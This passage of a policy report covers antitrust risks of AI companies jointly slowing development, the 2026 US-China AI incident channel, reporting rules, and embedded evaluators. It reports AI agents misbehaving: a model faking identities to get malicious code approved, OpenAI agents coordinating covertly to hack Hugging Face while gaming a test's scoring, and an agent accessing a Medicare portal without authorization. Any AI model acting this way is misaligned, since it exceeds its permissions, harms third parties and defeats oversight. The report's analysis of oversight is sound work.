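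The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs may claim three times their loss and can collect the full award from any one of the companies. In a hypothetical case where a slowdown makes 50 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion.

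### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing information about threats is the easiest case under competition law because a description of an attack, unlike a release date, reveals nothing about a company's prices or plans. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese groups that copied their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said only that his staff monitor such things. Letting a rival examine an unreleased model is a harder case. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the rival may infer commercially sensitive facts from the model.

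Designing common safety tests is usually ordinary joint research. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. The antitrust risk increases if a company has to pass a test before it can sell, because whoever writes the test can use it against competitors. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, the newsletter aicentral makes this objection to the thresholds that leading developers share.

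Other industries have abused safety standards in this way. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's antitrust award stand. Publishing the criteria and giving newcomers a say in the testing body would make similar abuse less likely.

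A joint delay of releases is much riskier, although the risk depends heavily on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should also pause work on similar models. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of their four versions. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If the companies sign a contract with each other, a court may condemn it outright. If each company instead signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to stop, they can better argue that the court should apply the rule of reason, but one company's failed test still delays another's product. If the law requires the pause, the antitrust risk disappears.

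The conditional commitments described in the previous section conflict with competition law. A pause works better if the companies commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but each of these also helps a plaintiff prove an agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. This is close to a promise to match other developers, though it states only an expectation and doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. If OpenAI had replied "so would we", a plaintiff could have argued that the exchange was an agreement.

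A joint cap on research compute is harder to classify because it may increase what customers can buy today. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, research takes 64% of a company's compute and customers get 19%. Capping research at 15% would free 49 percentage points. If all of that went to customers, their share would rise to 68%, more than three and a half times as much, and prices would probably fall. But customers would lose future improvements, and antitrust law also protects competition to innovate.

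The legal risk of a cap on research compute could depend on how the cap is defined and monitored. A cap on the share of compute used for research leaves companies free to buy as many chips as they like, but a fixed total could lead them to buy fewer, and chip makers might then complain of a buyers' cartel. Publishing how much compute each company uses for research would also give its rivals useful information. An outside auditor could avoid this by reporting only whether each company is under the cap.

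The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight, a law firm, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is far easier to defend, but it leaves out the restraint that advocates of pacing want.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI under a newer name) in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They seek triple damages and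 an injunction.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and that they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' same-day replies were the acceptance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also replied in support.

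They also cite Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's remark that companies needn't wait for one as evidence of intent. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

The plaintiffs will have trouble showing what the companies agreed to do. Amodei and Altman both promised embedded evaluators, which don't reduce output, and Musk wrote only three words. None of them named a date, a speed or a limit. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that three of the companies were in direct contact, but the companies could have discussed safety without agreeing to slow down. If the talks produced a timetable, the plaintiffs' case is much stronger.

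The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument closely follows *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs don't claim that the danger is fake, and they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption.

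The reported rulings so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, according to a mid-November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether there was an agreement or whether it was illegal.

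### Exemptions, guidance and partial protection

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson dismissed the idea of a waiver, saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. On 17 September he said nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

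Two officials from the Biden administration also see no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, says existing law covers dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, says companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

Kanter is right about dangers to customers, who can take their money elsewhere. But nobody pays a company to protect outsiders, and a company that does so may lose customers to a faster rival. The threat of lawsuits over dangerous products helps, but only up to the amount the company can pay.

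Woodward was considering an update to a policy statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2014. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as attack signatures or defences, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They did not say the same about sharing prices, output or business plans, so even a version rewritten for AI might not cover the pace of development. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance that help reduce the risks of frontier models. Neither the 2015 law nor the draft mentions an agreement to delay a product.

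Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether officials currently intend to challenge a specific proposal. This could settle doubts about a joint test or an incident database. But a favourable letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the Buist plaintiffs could have sued even if the companies had received one.

In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Joint research was presumed safe from antitrust challenge if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. A pause among all the leading AI developers would have failed that condition by design, because the more complete the pause, the fewer independent efforts remain. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 over the objection of FTC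 Commissioner Andrew Ferguson. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 but had not issued any by July.

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2019 text) gives joint research partial protection. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the agencies in time, damages are limited to the actual loss, which would reduce the $1.8 billion above to $600 million. One of the Act's stated aims is to promote innovation (U.S. Congress, 1993), so an agreement to slow development fits it badly. The Act does not protect agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) interprets this as excluding a joint pause. It also excludes most restrictions on a member's other research, so a compute cap would probably not be protected.

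| | Likely test under section 1 | 2014 statement | Research Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing threat information** | Rule of reason | Helps with cyber threats | Helps if part of joint research |
| **Common safety tests** | Rule of reason | Doesn't apply | Helps |
| **Joint delay of releases** | Probably illegal outright | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| **Joint cap on research compute** | Unsettled | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

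Felstead wants Congress to amend the research Act to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, subject to review. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance. One of them doubts that agencies should weigh safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and would soon be asked to weigh other social goals too. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about waivers suggests. The table supports his view on tests and threats, but not on the two measures that would slow companies down.

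### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to foreign companies whose agreements take effect in the European market. It covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Its examples include deals that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which fairly describes a slowdown.

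In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. An agreement among AI companies to hold back AI would take a similar form, although it would restrict a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it.

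Article 101 does allow agreements that bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose no unnecessary restrictions and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission applied this exception to an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. This is a better precedent for AI companies than any of the American cases above. However, nobody can measure how much a six-month delay reduces the risk from AI the way engineers can measure how much electricity a washing machine uses.

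### Orders from governments

A company isn't conspiring with its competitors if it stops work because a statute requires it to. Felstead therefore considers the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term, to be a law that makes developers stop at specified thresholds.

Encouragement from officials isn't enough to exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The White House Accord is voluntary, so President Trump's signature probably wouldn't protect the companies if they discussed release dates at their regular meetings on standards.

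Congress has sometimes authorised agreements among competitors in advance. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for an agreement to slow AI development, the government would have to argue that slowing down helps national defence. It would be hard to persuade people who think national defence is served by winning the AI race.

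An agreement between states protects companies from antitrust liability once a government turns it into an order. In 1981 Japan agreed, without signing a treaty, to limit its car exports to the United States. The US Attorney General assured the Japanese ambassador that carmakers would not violate antitrust law by complying with quotas their government imposed. The United States and China could do something similar for AI, with each government ordering its own developers to comply. But a joint declaration by the two presidents would leave American companies exposed to antitrust liability until Congress acted.

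### Who gains if output falls

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar charge against pacing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

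Critics accuse AI companies of agreeing among themselves to do less and of seeking rules that keep newcomers out. Antitrust law can apply to private agreements, but it mostly doesn't apply to lobbying. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that hurt trucking companies. If Anthropic persuades Congress to pass a law that drives start-ups out of the market, voters may punish Congress, but the start-ups can't bring an antitrust suit against Anthropic for lobbying.

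The cartel charge rests on sound economics. Suppose two developers evenly split a market worth $30 billion a year, and each spends $10 billion on research, mostly to avoid falling behind. Each keeps $5 billion. If both cut research to $4 billion and hold on to their customers, each keeps $11 billion, though neither would have risked the cut alone. They would gain this even if AI were perfectly safe. The American Conservative points out that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue, so it would benefit from the savings.

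Companies may be sincere about a slowdown that is also profitable for them, but the terms of their agreement show how much they stand to gain. They save little if they must use the freed compute for customers or safety research. If they can buy fewer chips instead, they keep the savings, and their customers get nothing in return for slower progress.

The effect on newcomers depends on which companies the rules bind. A limit that applies only at the frontier holds back the leaders while other companies catch up, but once those companies reach the limit, they can't overtake the leaders. The cost of compliance could be a more serious barrier. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A start-up could hardly afford $200 million a year. Duties that increase with a company's compute, or evaluators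 paid from public funds, would reduce this problem.

The main reply to both charges is that a slowdown protects people who are not customers. In the earlier example, slower progress cost subscribers $600 million. Reducing the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten thousand would be worth $1 billion to the public, so a slowdown could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. But no court can check a figure like one in ten thousand, and a company that would save $6 billion a year by slowing down has a reason to exaggerate the reduction in risk.

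Nick Rowley, the Buist plaintiffs' lead lawyer, accepts that AI is dangerous, unlike those critics of the companies who think the danger is invented. He says AI could "kill us all" if private companies control safety through self-serving agreements. A limit set by a public agency would meet his objection, and it would also mean that those who profit from AI no longer estimate its risk. Trump rejected calls for such regulation in September.

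## Incident channels and reporting pacts

A government can report an AI accident without promising to slow AI development. The United States and China both refuse to slow down, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a line to warn each other about AI incidents.

Suppose AI agents on Chinese servers start breaking into American power companies. U.S. officials would have to decide within hours whether Beijing had ordered it. If Beijing told them that a Chinese developer had lost control of its agents, and sent a list of server addresses to block, that might prevent retaliation and would help stop the intrusion. Beijing could send the same message to cover a deliberate attack, so the list would be more valuable than the claim that the developer had lost control.

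### What a reporting pact has to settle

Parties to a reporting pact first have to define an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls an event an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard if it could plausibly have done so. A pact that covered only incidents would leave out a model's failed attempt to copy itself to an outside server, even though other developers could learn a lot from it.

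Including hazards means more false alarms. Suppose a country's developers log 10,000 odd behaviours a year, ten of them serious. If a screening team forwards nine of the serious ones and 1% of the harmless ones, it sends about 109 reports. The receiving government would read about eleven false alarms for every serious case, and might stop reading the reports.

Incidents during tests are a difficult case for reporting pacts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model that, in a British security test, created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. A pact that exempted tests would not cover this incident.

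A developer usually knows the most about its model, but the victim of an incident may notice the damage first. If only governments can use the reporting channel, a company must tell an agency, which must then tell the channel's operator, and each step delays the report.

The deadline depends on whether the reporting period starts when the incident happens, when somebody notices it, or when the developer realises that its own model was responsible. These moments can be more than a week apart.

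The first message about an incident could give only the time, the systems affected and what the receiver should do. A full account takes longer and can be dangerous, because a precise description of how an agent escaped also shows others how to repeat it. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items for a report and makes only seven compulsory.

Finally, the parties have to agree on what the receiver may do with a report. If a developer that hides an accident has a 25% chance of being found out, hiding it is cheaper than reporting it unless the penalty for concealment is more than four times what reporting would cost in fines and lost customers. Governments can rarely penalize each other that heavily, so they need to keep the cost of reporting low. In American aviation, pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which can't punish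 them, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The United States and China could similarly promise not to use each other's reports to justify sanctions, although neither could stop the other's intelligence services from reading them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They added the incident channel when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House published its text on 25 September, and China's State Council did so a day later.

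| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Next round** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), both leaders agreed to use his term. But Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "AI".

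Trump uses his term for all AI, so the two names probably don't reflect a dispute about scope. But researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far smarter than people, and an official could use that definition to claim that no "SI incident" has ever happened. A pact with real duties would need the same definition in both languages.

Neither text includes a deadline, a list of contents or an office to call. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter as much as the AI channel if an AI incident looks like an attack.

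In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes the channel as a line each government could use to warn the other quickly about serious trouble with its models. This suggests that the government whose companies built the model would send the warning. It leaves open who would report a criminal gang in a third country that downloads a Chinese model and uses it against American hospitals.

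Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites Xinhua. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had ruled out any "major military operation" without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

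According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. A soldier who approves 200 targets an hour is involved in some sense, but has an average of only 18 seconds for each decision. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

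In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent by promising that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but so far the only evidence for it is one American official's account of a conversation.

On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about them or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two presidents planned to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

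### What companies have to tell governments

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the channel will carry little information because AI companies in both countries don't give their governments the information it needs. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that might change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

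Lee and Hedlin also doubt that the US government could evaluate the reports it did get. The main federal body for testing AI has $15 million a year, or about $250,000 for each of the 59 notable models American developers released in 2025. Britain's institute has almost $90 million, and British developers released one such model.

Several laws outside Washington do require reports.

| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | How soon |
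|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents | State officials | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| **EU AI Act** and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
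| **China's cybersecurity reporting measures**, since November 2025 | Significant cybersecurity incidents | Regulators, and in some cases the police | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

Californian officials may forward incident reports to the federal government, so there is already a legal way for a developer's report to reach the White House. The EU may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an agreement to protect it. Lee and Hedlin's argument mentions the state laws but understates how useful they are to the federal government.

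The definitions are a bigger problem. For the most part, California's law covers loss of control or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law might not cover an agent that broke into a foreign ministry and read its files.

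China's reporting deadlines are very short, but they apply to network operators and depend on the damage to their networks. A model that deceived its testers without disrupting anything would probably not have to be reported. Lee and Hedlin write that the Chinese government has ample power over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs.

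Both governments have started to fill these gaps. Chinese officials have visited developers to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating body Trump announced in October, is designing ways to report AI incidents to the government, but it can't compel anyone to use them. Representatives of AI companies met US officials in early December to discuss the White House Accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and wanted the independent committee overseeing this work to meet by 31 January 2027. However, a report to a company's own committee still doesn't reach the people who would use the channel.

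### What companies tell the OECD

AI companies already file reports under only one international system, and it is voluntary. In 2023 the G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to show how organisations apply the code. Each participating organisation fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and funds safety research. The OECD publishes the answers and asks for yearly updates, but it doesn't verify them.

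Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies, and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not take part.

The OECD analysed these filings in *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025). It found that organisations evaluate risks with a mixture of technical tests, outside experts and their own procedures, and that big technology companies tend to have more advanced methods than others. Tools for labelling AI-generated content were still at an early stage outside a few large companies. These findings are based on what organisations wrote about themselves, and a company may not follow the procedures it describes or may describe careful work badly.

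The OECD questionnaire's main limitation for an incident pact is that it covers how an organisation handles incidents, not what happened in each one. A company can describe its incident team in April, have a serious accident in June, and not have to file anything with the OECD until the next update. But the filings could help build an incident channel, because they show which companies already have a team and a procedure for incidents.

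### Three older arrangements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. The agreement didn't require either side to report anything. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders would have seen carrier planes heading towards a war without knowing why.

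A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships and called for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, but it didn't limit the number of ships. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them, so people who understood ships could settle complaints before politicians got involved.

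The United States and China have had similar maritime talks since 1998, but in August 2022 China cancelled a round because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. An AI channel could be just as vulnerable to unrelated disputes.

The third arrangement, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, followed the Soviet government's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months later. The state where an accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" if the accident may release radioactive material across a border and endanger another country. Recipients may use the information freely unless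 the notifying state provided it in confidence.

| | Hotline (1963) | Incidents at Sea (1972) | Early Notification (1986) | US–China channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An emergency, as leaders judge it | Collisions, damage and other incidents at sea | A release that may endanger another country | "SI" or "AI" incidents, undefined |
| **Sender and receiver** | The two leaders | The two navies, through attachés | The state concerned, to affected states and the UN's nuclear agency | The two governments |
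| **Deadline** | None | "Timely" | "Forthwith" | None published |
| **Duty to send?** | No | Yes | Yes | None published |

Even the nuclear accident notification convention relies on each state to recognise that its own accident qualifies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that most likely came from the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and its neighbours never received a notification. Other countries could still measure the ruthenium, but a break-in by AI agents may leave no sign of who built them, so outside checks on reports are more important for AI.

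The naval agreement is probably the best model for routine AI incidents. These incidents are frequent and mostly small and technical, so specialists who meet regularly could learn more from them than two presidents could. A hotline would still be necessary for the rare incident that looks like an act of war.

### Two incidents and a 72-hour clock

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

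According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The table assumes a hypothetical rule requiring a report within 72 hours and shows the earliest date each company could have sent a report covering what it knew, counting in whole days.

| The clock starts when | Deadline | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, from 20 July |
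|---|---|---|---|
| **The attack begins** (11 July) | 14 July | Up to 2 days late | 6 days late |
| **The attack ends** (13 July) | 16 July | On time | 4 days late |
| **Hugging Face discloses it** (16 July) | 19 July | On time | 1 day late |
| **OpenAI links it to its agents** (20 July) | 23 July | On time | On time |

Under the last version, OpenAI could have waited until 23 July, twelve days after the attack began, and still complied. It would also have had no duty to report if it had never investigated. A deadline that runs from the developer's own discovery therefore favours developers with poor monitoring. If the deadline ran from the start of the attack instead, OpenAI would have been in breach before it knew there was anything to report.

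A workable rule could set two deadlines. Hugging Face would send a short warning within 72 hours of noticing the intrusion, even if it did not know who was behind it. Any developer whose agents might be involved would then have a few days to check its logs and answer. The full explanation could come later. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on 26 August, 34 days after the latest deadline in the table. That would be far too late for a first warning but reasonable for a detailed investigation.

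California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August if OpenAI counted from 20 July, assuming the attack met the state's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI could have argued that it didn't, because nobody was reported hurt.

The other incident took longer to become public. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to a ChinaTechNews.com article of 26 September. Even if this happened on 30 June, a 72-hour reporting deadline counted from the access would have passed on 3 July, and a first report on 26 September would have been 85 days late. OpenAI may have told Australian officials privately before then. If it recognised the intrusion only in September, a deadline counted from discovery might not have passed by 26 September.

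The US–China channel would have done little in either case. Washington would have had a reason to warn Beijing about Hugging Face, because Chinese developers also keep models there, but for the first week OpenAI couldn't have told Washington whose agents were involved. Australia, which needed the warning about Medicare, isn't a party to the channel.

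## Mutual monitoring and how well it can detect a breach

An incident report is only as reliable as whoever sends it, so parties to an agreement on AI will want to check each other's conduct themselves or have somebody they trust do it. Checking is easiest when a company invites the inspectors in, and hardest between governments that suspect each other of cheating.

### Evaluators inside the company

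Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were also short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI. To split the agents' 70,000 messages between them and read them all in six eight-hour days, each would have had to read about eight a minute. They left much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three.

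An embedded evaluator stays longer and sees more. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Its six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

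So far, METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's lowest tier is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic.

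| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Amodei promised a permanent place | No customer data, legal matters or model architecture |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may freely talk to |
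| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced | One training run |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is considerably less than Altman promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also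 ask to talk to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

Apollo negotiated a partial remedy. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo's team something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers will know that information is missing even though they won't learn what the employee said. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to describe its restrictions an essential part of the pilot.

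For mutual monitoring, what assessors are assigned to check may matter more than whether they have access to a company's Slack. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR could probably find out whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, but if OpenAI promised the same wait, none of its four assessors would currently be assigned to check it.

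### Who pays, and who chooses

On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that day setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Under those conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

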